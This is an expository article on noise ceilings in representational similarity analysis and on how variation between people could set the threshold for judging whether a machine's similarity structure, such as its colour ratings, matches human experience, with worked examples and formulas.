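# Human variation and noise ceilings as thresholds for similarity of experience between people and machines

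## What is compared, and the proposal to let human differences set the limit

A similarity structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among a set of items, such as colours, tones or smells, for one person or one machine. Most people find red closer to orange than to green, and enough such comparisons make a map of a person's colours. Psychologists have drawn such maps for more than a century. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) documents that philosophers and neuroscientists have more recently begun to use them to describe conscious experience, because a position on a map carries far more information than a report such as "I saw red". Researchers can draw the same maps for machines. A language model can rate how similar two colours are, and the internal activity of an image-recognition network is more alike for some pairs of pictures than for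 others.

Experiential character is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as how red looks. If an experience's place in a similarity structure fixed its character, a machine with a human similarity structure would have experiences of a human character, provided it had experiences at all. This condition applies throughout, because a machine might produce a perfect table of colour differences without experiencing anything.

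In practice, no machine's structure will match a human's exactly, so anyone who infers shared experience from shared structure must say how much difference to allow. A limit chosen by personal preference would decide the answer in advance. Differences among people offer a less arbitrary basis for the limit, and neuroscientists already use them to compute a noise ceiling, the estimated best average score that any single model could reach against a group's data.

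### From ratings to a correlation

The direct way to obtain a similarity structure is to present two items and ask how different they seem. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, also list indirect ways, such as asking people to pick the odd one out of three items or to arrange items so that similar ones sit close together. In an example of the direct method, person A rates the difference within each of the six pairs formed by red, orange, green and blue, on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different).

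| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Green | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

This table is A's dissimilarity matrix. Each colour differs from itself by 0 and the lower half repeats the upper, so only six numbers are needed: red-orange 1, red-green 6, red-blue 5, orange-green 4, orange-blue 6, green-blue 3. Person B's ratings for the same pairs, in the same order, are 2, 6, 6, 4, 5 and 3.

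Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their dissimilarity matrices over the same items. To find the Pearson correlation, one multiplies, for each pair of colours, the deviation of A's rating from A's mean (4.17) by the deviation of B's rating from B's mean (4.33). The six products add up to 14.67. The squared deviations add up to 18.83 for A and 13.33 for B, so the correlation is 14.67 / √(18.83 × 13.33), or 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall in perfect proportion. Adding a point to each of B's ratings, or halving them all, would leave the result at 0.93, so a person who merely uses the scale more cautiously than another does not count as having a different structure.

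The same calculation works for a brain region or a computer model, using differences between activity patterns instead of ratings. Comparing the activity directly would require working out which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit in a network. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains that RSA avoids this step because both matrices list the same items.

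### What would make 0.93 enough

The number 0.93 has no fixed meaning on its own, as Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) show in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 93 colours, and averaged the ratings within each group. They then gave the colours, as hexadecimal codes, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models that are by now several generations old. GPT-4's similarity matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with that of the typical group. The correlation was 0.71 for LAB, a standard formula for placing colours in a three-dimensional space, and 0.60 for RGB, the coding of a computer screen. The colour-blind group reached only 0.57, so by this measure it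 was less similar to the typical group than RGB was. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that a simple correlation provides no absolute measure of equivalence and makes sense only beside other correlations.

They also object that a high correlation can rest on coarse agreement (reds are unlike blues) while the finer order among the reds is wrong. Their remedy, unsupervised alignment, removes the colour names and searches for the matching of items under which the two structures agree best. Four colours allow 24 matchings. For A and B, the correct one gives a correlation of 0.93 and the next best 0.80, so the ratings alone are enough to identify which of B's colours is A's red. With 93 colours, the method matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours to the same colours in the typical group, against 4.3 per cent for LAB and 7.5 per cent for the colour-blind group. GPT-4 and LAB had differed by only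 0.06 in correlation. Alignment is a much stricter test than correlation, and probably a better one for studying how particular shades look, but it leaves open whether 91.4 per cent is close enough.

### Structuralism

Structuralism is the view that the place of an experience in a similarity structure fixes its character. If it is right, a match in structure bears on experience. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, defend this view mainly as a point about method, arguing that scientists can pick out an experience only by its relations to other experiences and have no plausible access to any private inner quality beyond those relations. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, makes the stronger claim that the specific character of an experience consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. On this view, a change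 to one experience changes the others as well.

An example from Lyre shows how relations alone could identify an experience. Three unmarked points that lie 3, 4 and 5 metres apart can be told apart by their distances, but the corners of an equilateral triangle cannot. A's four colours are like the uneven triangle. Red is the only one that differs from the others by 1, 5 and 6; orange differs by 1, 4 and 6, green by 3, 4 and 6, and blue by 3, 5 and 6. Even without its name, each colour has a unique profile of differences. For a structuralist, being an experience of red consists in having a certain profile within the full space of possible colours.

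Lyre's main argument against the rival view is that it makes similarity hard to explain. If the qualities of red and orange were wholly intrinsic, for example, it would be unclear why they resemble each other. He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

Others hold that character has an intrinsic side that structure does not determine. In *Phenomenal Structuralism*, Chalmers (2012) considers describing each colour experience with three coordinates. Pure red is (1, 0, 1) if the axes are red, blue and brightness, in that order, but pure blue has the same coordinates if the first two axes are swapped. The coordinates alone therefore do not determine which of the two colours a person sees. A structuralist can reply that the real colour space, like A's four colours, is lopsided enough to tell the axes apart. Chalmers expects the problem to return, because someone who had never seen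 colour could learn every structural fact about seeing a rose and still not know what seeing one is like.

Much of the research on similarity structures does not depend on whether there is more to experience than its structure. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, distinguish methodological structuralists, who think that science can know only the structure of experience, from ontic structuralists, who think that there is nothing else to know. Fleming and Shea add that the method is sound even if the ontic view is false. Patterns of activity in the brain area V4 mirror the similarity structure of colour and those in V1 do not, which is evidence that V4 has a part in colour experience whether or not similarities make the experience what it is. Inferring the character of a machine's experience from its structure, however, requires the ontic view, or at least a dependable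 link between structure and character that carries over from brains to machines. Even the ontic view is limited, since Lyre says that his account concerns which experience a conscious state is, and leaves the question of when a state is conscious to other theories.

### The proposal

Structuralism, taken strictly, makes shared experience rare. Two structures are indistinguishable only if one can pair their items so that every relation is preserved. A and B fail that test on red alone, because only B finds green and blue equally far from it. Fink and colleagues accept this consequence and expect considerable variation between individuals, since nervous systems develop differently. They hold that only a person's complete structure reveals what that person now experiences, and that "all else is approximation."

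Most people would still say that A and B both see red when they look at a tomato, and that a one-point difference in how far red lies from blue is too small to change that. The proposal extends this tolerance to machines. If two people can differ by some amount and still count as sharing an experience, then a machine that differs from people by no more than that amount should count as sharing it too, if it has experiences. Part of the appeal is fairness, since it would be odd to require a machine to be closer to A than A's own sister could be.

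Neuroscientists have worked out this comparison in detail for a different purpose, judging how well a computer model captures a brain. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) collect two sets of distances: those between every two brains in a sample, and those between the model and each brain. The model passes if the two sets do not differ at a chosen level of statistical significance and the model's distances are not systematically larger. Researchers have tended to emphasise how far a model falls short of a ceiling computed from repeated measurements of the same participants, but Feather and colleagues argue that they should also report how well one brain matches another. By that measure, models are closer to the limit than they had seemed. In recordings from the part of the macaque brain that serves object recognition, they reach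 about 90 per cent of the level between animals.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, use differences between subjects to decide how a model may be compared with a brain. They look for the strictest set of mathematical functions that translates one subject's neural responses into another's as accurately as possible, and then allow only those functions between the model and a brain, in both directions. The test is whether the model could "masquerade" as a typical subject. This limits both how much a model may differ from the subjects and in what ways. A single correlation cannot limit both, because a machine may differ from people by as much as they differ from each other, but in a way that no person does. Both groups want good models of brains, and neither draws a conclusion about experience.

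### Three questions in one

The proposal conflates three questions that need different evidence: how much people differ, how to derive a limit from those differences, and what can be concluded about a machine that stays within that limit.

How much people differ is an empirical question, but a figure such as 0.93 includes measurement noise as well as real differences. If A rated the six pairs again next week, a few numbers would change, so part of the gap between A and B is noise. The human range, meaning the spread of real structural differences between people in a stated population, must exclude this noise. Otherwise a careless experiment would make people look more varied than they are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own test, where small samples and noisy recordings can let many models reach the threshold.

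The rule is a separate choice, and the four colours show how much depends on it. Suppose a machine rates the six pairs 2, 5, 6, 3, 6 and 2, and a third person, C, rates them 3, 6, 4, 5, 5 and 2.

| Compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.93 |
| A and C | 0.76 |
| B and C | 0.72 |
| Machine and A | 0.87 |
| Machine and B | 0.90 |
| Machine and C | 0.64 |

The machine fails when it is compared with A and B alone, because it is further from each of them than they are from each other. With C in the group, the average correlation between people drops to 0.80 and the machine's average correlation with people is 0.81, so it passes. If the rule uses the worst pair instead of the average, the machine fails again, because its lowest correlation with a person is 0.64 and the lowest between two people is 0.72. The machine's ratings stayed the same while the reference population (the people whose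 differences set the human range) and the pass mark (the rule for how close a machine must be) changed. Data on human variation can show how each choice affects the result, but not which choice to make.

Better measurement will not settle what a pass shows, because that is a philosophical question. Someone who sides with Chalmers can accept every number in the table and still deny that the machine's red looks like anyone's. A structuralist has a different difficulty. The proposal depends on A, B and C sharing the experience of red despite their differences, and the correlations between them are not evidence that they do. If they do not, a machine that is as close to them as they are to one another is only another member of a group in which each individual sees something slightly different.

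## How a noise ceiling is computed and what it was built for

The correlations above for A, B and C each compare two individuals. A noise ceiling is computed by comparing each individual with an average, which behaves differently from one person's data. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) set out the procedure that later studies of dissimilarity matrices still follow. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt and colleagues, 2023) extended the toolbox and explained the logic of the ceiling in more detail.

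To score a model, researchers correlate its dissimilarity matrix with each person's and average the results. These matrices differ from person to person, so no single matrix can correlate perfectly with all of them. The noise ceiling is the average score that the true model would reach, meaning the structure that underlies the group's data. Nobody knows that structure, so Nili and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on its score.

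### The two bounds

To compute the upper bound for A, B and C, we first standardise each person's six ratings by subtracting that person's mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that nobody gains influence by using more of the scale. We then average the three standardised matrices and correlate each person's matrix with that average. The correlations are 0.96 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.89 for C, and their mean, 0.93, is the upper bound.

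The lower bound is computed the same way, except that each person is compared with the average of the others. A correlates at 0.91 with the average of B and C, B at 0.88 with the average of A and C, and C at 0.75 with the average of A and B. The lower bound is the mean of these correlations, 0.85.

No matrix could score above 0.93 with these three people. Kriegeskorte explains why with a picture in *Advanced topics in RSA*, a set of lecture slides. Each person's standardised matrix is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the people's points, so it is also the matrix with the highest average correlation with theirs. The true model cannot score higher than the average and will normally score lower, because the average is overfitted to the chance variation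 in these particular ratings.

The lower bound avoids overfitting because each person is predicted from an average that excludes their own data. But it is usually too low, because an average of two or even nine people is an imperfect estimate of what the group has in common, and the true model would usually predict the excluded person better. Schütt and colleagues describe both bounds as scores of a single, excessively flexible model that can set every entry of the matrix freely. The upper bound is its score on the people whose data set those entries, which is too high, and the lower bound is its score on someone new, which is too low.

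The upper bound holds in every sample, but the lower bound holds only on average over many samples, so in a small group the true model could score below it by chance.

### The formulas

If the matrices of every two of n people correlate at the same value, c, the bounds follow from n and c alone. Scaling each matrix so that its entries have a mean of zero and their squares add up to 1 simplifies the calculation, because the correlation between two matrices is then the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

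Multiplying one person's matrix by the average of all n in this way gives (1 + (n − 1)c)/n, because the person's own matrix contributes 1 and each of the others contributes c. This is not yet a correlation, since the average is shorter than the matrices that went into it, and one must divide by its length. The squared length of the average is also (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. Dividing that quantity by its own square root leaves the square root:

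upper bound = √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

For the lower bound, the average covers the n − 1 other people. Each of them contributes c, so the product is c. The squared length of this smaller average is (1 + (n − 2)c)/(n − 1), which gives:

lower bound = c / √((1 + (n − 2)c) / (n − 1))

With c = 0.40 and ten people, the upper bound is √(4.6/10), or 0.68, and the lower bound is 0.40/√(4.2/9), or 0.59. The two bounds get closer as the number of people increases.

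| Number of people (c = 0.40) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Both approach √c, which is 0.63 here and is the true model's score in this simplified case. The square root arises because each person's matrix departs from the shared structure, through noise or real peculiarity, and each departure multiplies the correlation by √c. The correlation between two people contains this factor twice, which gives √c × √c, or c, while the correlation between one person and the shared structure contains it only once.

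In real groups, the correlations between pairs are not all equal. The upper formula is still exact if c is the average over all pairs, and the lower one is usually a good approximation. A, B and C have an average correlation of 0.80, so the upper formula gives 0.93 and the lower gives 0.84.

### Two different standards

Suppose a model scores 0.50 with the ten people in the example. This is below the lower bound of 0.59, so by the usual reading the model still lacks something. But pairs of these people correlate at only 0.40, so the model is closer to the average person than another person would be. A model can therefore fall short of the noise ceiling even when it differs from people no more than they differ from one another.

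The four-colour machine also falls below the lower bound of 0.85, although its average correlation with A, B and C was 0.81, just above the 0.80 between people. The people fall below it too. When each is used as a model of the other two, A scores 0.84, B 0.82 and C 0.74. In the larger example, an eleventh person from the same population would score about 0.40, far below the lower bound. Requiring machines to reach the ceiling would therefore hold them to a standard that ordinary people cannot meet. Feather and colleagues' test of models against brains applies the more lenient standard.

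Matching the correlation between two people, c, is a more lenient test than reaching the noise ceiling, and how much more lenient depends on how well people agree. A model whose matrix correlates at q with the shared structure will correlate at about q√c with individuals, provided its errors are unrelated to their peculiarities. The model therefore needs a q of 1 to reach the ceiling, but only √c to match the correlation between two people. The lower threshold for q is 0.95 when c is 0.90, 0.63 when c is 0.40, and 0.22 when c is 0.05.

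The last of these values is realistic for brain recordings. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, analysed scalp recordings (EEG) from 61 adults who looked at 55 street scenes from Berlin. They compared the similarity structure of the recordings with seventeen alternatives, most taken from pretrained vision models. The best, a version of the image model DINOv2, had an average rank correlation of 0.098 with the participants, about half the lower bound of 0.193. Solving the lower-bound formula for c gives a correlation of roughly 0.05 between two participants, so the model's correlation with a typical participant was about twice that of another participant. The model would therefore pass a threshold based on the raw agreement between people, even though Tan and Deng estimate that it accounts for only about a fifth of the reliable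 variance in the group's structure.

A participant's matrix contains a lot of measurement noise, while a model's contains none. Correlations between two participants are therefore lowered by noise in both matrices, and correlations between a model and a participant by noise in only one. Nili and colleagues warn against formally interpreting comparisons between candidates that noise affects to different degrees, such as a noiseless model and a brain recording. The comparison of 0.50 with 0.40 has this problem, so it doesn't show that DINOv2 is more typical of these participants than they are themselves. A fair comparison requires working out how much of the gap between people is noise, which means measuring the same people more than once.

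### How ceilings go wrong

In small samples the upper bound can be high even if the data contain no signal. When c is 0, the formula reduces to 1/√n, because each person still correlates with their own share of the average. Ten people answering at random would produce an upper bound of 0.32, and four people 0.50. Tan and Deng could test this because their recordings include the moments before each picture appeared, when brain activity cannot yet reflect it. For 61 people the formula predicts an upper bound of 0.128, and they measured 0.128, with a lower bound of 0.000.

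For this reason Tan and Deng express every model's score as a percentage of the lower bound. That is the safer choice, but it makes scores slightly too high, because the lower bound is too low. With ten people and c = 0.40, a perfect model would score 108 per cent. Tan and Deng also give a second estimate that does not use the ceiling. They divide the model's correlation with the group average by the square root of that average's reliability. DINOv2 reaches 51 per cent of the lower bound but 0.46 on this measure. The difference is small here and would be larger with fewer participants.

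Another error is to confuse c with √c. The correlation between two halves of a dataset, c, limits the share of variance that a model can explain. That share is the square of a correlation, so the highest correlation a model could achieve is √c. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, report a finding by van Bree and colleagues that researchers often treat c itself as the highest achievable correlation. In the example of the ten people, this mistake would put the ceiling at 0.40, and the model at 0.50 would seem to exceed it. The correct ceiling is 0.63, so the model is below it.

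The choice of correlation also matters, because each kind has its own best matrix. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the dissimilarities, when there is no good reason to expect a model's dissimilarities to be linearly related to the measured ones. For Spearman's rank correlation, one finds the best matrix by converting each person's matrix to ranks and averaging the ranks. Averaging the raw matrices would not generally give the best matrix, so a good model might exceed the supposed upper bound. No efficient method finds the best matrix for Kendall's τ_A, which depends on how many pairs of entries two matrices put in the same order. Nili and colleagues search for that matrix iteratively, while Schütt and colleagues use the average ranks as an approximation.

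The choice of correlation measure can determine which model appears to be right. Nili and colleagues simulated data for 12 people from a known structure of 92 objects, then tested that structure against several rivals. Some rivals only sorted the objects into categories, treating many pairs as equally different. With Kendall's τ_A, only the true structure reached the ceiling. With Spearman's correlation, two of these category models scored significantly higher than the true structure, and all three fell within the ceiling range. Kawakita and colleagues object to simple correlations because coarse agreement can produce a high value. Coarse agreement can also produce a score at the ceiling, so their objection applies there too.

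The best-documented error concerns one of the most prominent claims made with the method. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, tested 37 model representations against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a region that serves object recognition. The best came from a deep network trained on more than a million labelled images. No layer of the network reached the ceiling for the human data, though the last two came close. The researchers then reweighted the layers and added three features that separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from non-faces, and bodies from non-bodies. The combination rose above the lower edge of the ceiling, and they concluded that it "fully explained" the data.

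Six years later, *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* (Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2020) withdrew that ceiling. The original analysis had tested models against human data averaged across participants, to make the data comparable with data from macaques, but the ceiling reflected the variability between individual participants. Averaging cancels noise, so any reasonable model correlates more strongly with the average than with the individuals. In the ten-person example, the model that scores 0.50 with individuals would score 0.74 with their average, above the upper bound of 0.68 for individuals. It would seem to do as well as any model could, although a perfect model would score 0.93 with the same average.

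In the corrected analysis, the best model no longer reached the lower bound. The shortfall was not statistically significant. Storrs and colleagues consider the paper's other claims unaffected, but they accept that "fully explains" was too strong.

The correction required a new method because the best model had adjustable weights, which the researchers had fitted to brain data. For such models, Schütt and colleagues compute the ceiling only on the items held back for the test. Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, found that reweighted models can exceed a classically computed ceiling, and proposed an updated calculation. The ordinary ceiling is also the wrong reference when researchers adjust a machine's features to resemble people before comparing the two.

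### The purpose of the ceiling

Nili and colleagues introduced the ceiling to help researchers decide what to do next. If the best available model falls short of the ceiling, they should look for a better model. If the model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they should improve the experiment, because the data are too poor to reveal the model's remaining faults. Maier and colleagues, who study models that predict brain activity directly instead of through dissimilarity matrices, describe the same use and add that dividing scores by the ceiling makes them comparable across datasets.

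A study of face judgements used the ceiling in this way. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, had 864 people arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked, with 12 people judging each set of pairs. They tested six neural networks that shared a design but had learned different tasks. On randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six predicted people's judgements about equally well. Guo and colleagues then selected pairs on which the networks disagreed. On these pairs, two of the networks did clearly worse than the other four, and the gap between the best network and the ceiling widened. A machine that comes close to the ceiling on one set of colours or faces may therefore fall further below it on a set that better exposes its shortcomings.

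Neither Nili and colleagues nor Schütt and colleagues offer the ceiling as a criterion for two systems being the same. Schütt and colleagues say only that a model not significantly below it "cannot be statistically rejected", and that finding the model's remaining faults would take more data. As with Feather and colleagues' test, noisy data make this result easier to obtain, so if it counted as proof of sameness, machines would pass most easily in the noisiest experiments.

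The ceiling is also hard to use as a limit on human difference because its calculation does not separate differences between people from noise. A fixed model has one matrix for everybody, so it cannot match the peculiarities of both A and C, even if both have been measured perfectly. Schütt and colleagues therefore give two reasons why the ceiling lies below 1, noise and variability between subjects. A ceiling of 0.63 can come from ten people with identical colour structures who rate carelessly, or from ten people with different structures who rate with perfect consistency.

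## Separating measurement noise from real differences between people

A noise ceiling combines measurement noise with real differences between people, so setting the human range requires separating the two. Researchers do not always distinguish them. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, a brain-imaging study that uses RSA, includes "individual differences between subjects" in its definition of measurement noise. This is harmless when the question is how well a single model could fit everybody, but not when setting the human range, which consists of those differences.

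### Three parts of a matrix

One can think of a person's measured matrix as a sum:

measured matrix = shared structure + the person's own deviation + noise

If A finds orange and green closer than most people do, that is part of A's deviation. Whatever would change if A rated the colours again is noise. Suppose that each matrix has a variance of 1 and that the three parts are unrelated, so that their variances, s, d and e, add up to 1. Two people have only the shared structure in common, so their matrices correlate at s. This is the person-to-person correlation, c. Two measurements of the same person have both the shared structure and that person's deviation in common, so they correlate at s + d, which is the reliability, λ. Without noise, each person's matrix would have a variance of s + d, and two people would correlate at s/(s + d). This is the true person-to-person correlation, ρ. Multiplying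 ρ by λ gives s again, so:

c = ρλ

An experiment that tests everyone once yields only c, and many combinations of ρ and λ produce the same c. For example, a careless group of ten people and a diverse group of ten could have the same c.

| | Careless group | Diverse group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure (s) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Own deviation (d) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Noise (e) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reliability (λ) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
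| True person-to-person correlation (ρ) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Measured person-to-person correlation (c) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.68 |

The ceiling is the same for the careless people, who have similar structures but rate erratically, as for the diverse people, who rate consistently but have quite different structures. This is because its formulas contain only c and the number of people.

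Researchers could tell the groups apart by collecting more ratings from the same people. If everyone rated each pair four times and the researchers averaged each person's ratings, the noise variance would fall to a quarter. The measured c would then rise to 0.64 in the careless group but only to 0.47 in the diverse group. With unlimited repetitions, c would approach ρ, and the true model's score would approach √ρ, which is 0.89 for the careless group and 0.71 for the diverse one.

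### Testing people more than once

The direct way to estimate λ is to have people judge the same items twice and correlate each person's two matrices. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, explain that studies of facial impressions need this step because researchers can't distinguish a personal taste from a slip with only one set of ratings per person. A second set helps because the taste recurs and the slip usually doesn't. They use Hönekopp's beholder index, the share of stable variance that comes from private taste. Here it corresponds to d/(s + d), or 1 − ρ, so it would be 0.20 for the careless group and 0.50 for the diverse one. For ratings of dominance and trustworthiness, they found that private and shared taste explained similar amounts of variance.

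They also warn against relying on Cronbach's α, the usual measure of agreement in such studies, because it increases with the number of raters even if any two of them agree no better than before. As few as 29 people like those in the diverse group would produce an α of 0.95, although half of what is stable in each person's matrix is peculiar to that person. The high α means the group average is reliable.

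If a second session is impractical, researchers can divide one person's trials into two halves and correlate the resulting matrices. Each half contains less data than the whole and is therefore noisier, so the correlation between the halves, r, is too low. The Spearman-Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full data:

λ = 2r / (1 + r)

If scores from two halves of the data correlate at 0.67, the estimated reliability of the full data is 0.80. Comparing the first half of a session with the second is risky because people become practised or tired. Random splits avoid this problem, but the result of a single split depends partly on chance. *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed* (2024) reports that one kind of reaction-time score, with 30 people and 256 trials, needed about 5,400 random splits for a stable reliability estimate. Giving both halves roughly equal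 numbers of trials for each stimulus also improved accuracy. To split ratings for a complete dissimilarity matrix this way, each person must judge every pair at least twice.

Splitting the group in half does not give λ, because this method treats differences between people as noise and so cannot show how large they are. In Tan and Deng's study of street scenes, the split-half reliability of the group's average matrix was 0.578, or 0.732 after the Spearman-Brown correction to the full sample. This is the right quantity for judging how well a model fits the average.

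Retesting also depends on the person staying the same. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* (2025) states that the usual coefficient assumes perfectly stable true scores. If practice changes how people see the items, the two matrices will differ for a reason other than noise. The estimate of λ will then be too low, and dividing by it will make people look more alike than they are. If people instead remember and repeat their earlier answers, they will seem more reliable than they are, and their differences from others will seem larger.

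*Learning new perceptual skills* distinguishes measurement noise from fluctuations within a person, such as changes in alertness, and both of these from lasting differences between people. A passing mood can affect two measurements taken ten minutes apart in the same way and so be counted as a difference between people, whereas it would count as noise if the sessions were a month apart. Researchers therefore have to decide whether the human range should describe how people differ at a given moment or in the long run.

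### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between two people. To undo this, one divides by their reliability, or by the geometric mean if the two are not equally reliable:

ρ = c / √(λ₁λ₂)

*Processing bimodal stimuli* (Bimler, Izmailov and Paramei, 2013) reports the figures needed to try this on real people. Five students rated the dissimilarity of every pair from a set of 30 bars that varied in colour and orientation. They rated each pair twice, the second time with the bars' positions swapped.

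| Participant | Correlation between own two sets of ratings | Reliability of the two sets averaged (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Participant 2's ratings correlated at 0.76 with participant 1's, but their own two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.67. This is because Bimler and colleagues averaged each person's two ratings before comparing people, but compared each person with themselves using single ratings, which are noisier. The Spearman-Brown correction in the last column removes this mismatch. The average correlation between people was 0.52 and the average λ is 0.78, which gives a ρ of about 0.67. Without the correction, ρ would have been 0.81 and the five students would have looked much more alike. For individual pairs of students, the corrected values range from 0.52 to 0.88.

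The formula can also show whether noise alone could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which test questions language models answer differently when the prompt contains irrelevant text. These patterns barely correlated between models. On one benchmark, the reliabilities were high enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have been measured as at least 0.22, so noise alone could not explain the result.

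With few repetitions, the correction becomes erratic. Suppose the estimate of the careless group's λ from a short experiment could fall anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65, when the true value is 0.50. Dividing c = 0.40 by these values gives a ρ anywhere from 0.62 to 1.14, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction also requires that one person's noise be unrelated to another's. If everyone judges the pairs in the same order, fatigue may distort the same pairs for all of them, which raises c and makes people look more alike than they are.

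The correct divisor depends on which sides of the comparison are noisy. When a noiseless machine is compared with a person, only the person's data are noisy, so one divides by √λ instead of λ. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the underlying rule from classical test theory, that a measured score correlates with the true score at the square root of the measure's reliability. For machines that are also noisy, the study took the average correlation between the predictions of ten variants of each network as the model's reliability, then set the ceiling at the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. A language model whose colour ratings change from one run to the next would need the same treatment.

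Omitting the square root treats a reliability as the highest achievable correlation, the mistake described earlier. Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) reviewed the literature in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* and concluded that this is probably the most common reading of split-half reliability. If a machine correlates at 0.60 with someone from the diverse group, whose λ is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.89, or 0.67. Dividing by 0.80 would give 0.75. Dividing by λ is correct when comparing two people, because both matrices contain noise.

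### Predicting a person's other judgements

If people have stable structures of their own, a person's data should predict that person's held-out judgements better than someone else's data do. In the careless group, a person's first matrix would correlate at 0.50 with their second and at 0.40 with another person's. In the diverse group, these correlations would be 0.80 and 0.40. In each group, the difference between the two correlations is d, the share of the variance due to the person's own deviation.

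The competing prediction has to come from one other person, because an average contains less noise than one person's data. The average of the other nine people would predict a held-out matrix at 0.59 in both groups. In the careless group, this is a better prediction than the person's own earlier data gives, even though everyone in that group has a real deviation. A researcher who compared people only with the group average could wrongly conclude that these deviations don't exist.

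*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.7 million judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. Hebart and colleagues estimated that a model could predict at most about 68 per cent of the choices, based on the disagreement between people, or 86 per cent, based on the consistency of people's own repeated choices. They treat the higher figure as an upper bound because the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other trials, when people could still remember their first answer. Memory may therefore explain some of the gap, but they expect that models of individual participants would capture much that a common model misses.

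### Stable habits

Repeating a measurement removes only the errors that change from one session to the next. A habit in how someone answers will recur in every session, and all the methods above will count it as a real difference between people.

Suppose a person experiences the four colours exactly as A does but uses only the two ends of the scale, giving a 7 to every pair that A rates 5 or higher and a 0 to the rest. Their ratings would be 0, 7, 7, 0, 7 and 0, and would correlate with A's at 0.85, lower than the 0.93 between A and B, whose ratings really differed. If this person's ratings were perfectly reliable, the correction would leave the 0.85 unchanged. A rank correlation would raise it only to 0.89, because the person's answers no longer distinguish between pairs that A tells apart.

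Some habits in how people use a rating scale are easier to remove. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* sets aside differences in how high people's ratings are overall, since these may only reflect such habits, and counts a difference as personal only if people favour different voices. The Pearson correlation already ignores differences in overall level when it is used to compare dissimilarity matrices.

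People can also interpret the task differently. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, one participant's matrix was more similar to simple models of image features than to the other participants' matrices. This participant reported arranging the objects by shape instead of by category. That choice may be weak evidence of how the objects looked to them, and other instructions might have removed the difference. The same doubt applies to Bimler and colleagues' students. Participant 5 gave relatively more weight to orientation and participants 1 and 2 gave more to colour. The pattern held in both sets of ratings, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But the instructions asked for the total dissimilarity of two bars, and the students may have seen the bars the same way and disagreed about how much a change of angle should count. Reports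 of personal colour spaces are open to the same objection.

The best defence is to check the ratings against a different task. In *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) had 23 people arrange pictures from ten categories, four pictures in each, so that similar ones were close together. The same people then watched a sequence of these pictures in a brain scanner and reported when one repeated. They were more likely to mistake two different pictures for the same one if they had placed the two close together. A person's own arrangement predicted these mistakes, and their response times, better than another participant's did. A quirk in how someone uses a rating scale would not make them confuse particular pictures. In a separate sample, the differences between people were also stable over time. The differences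 clearly affected more than people's answers about similarity, although a habit such as attending to shape in both tasks could still produce the result.

### Treating different people as repetitions

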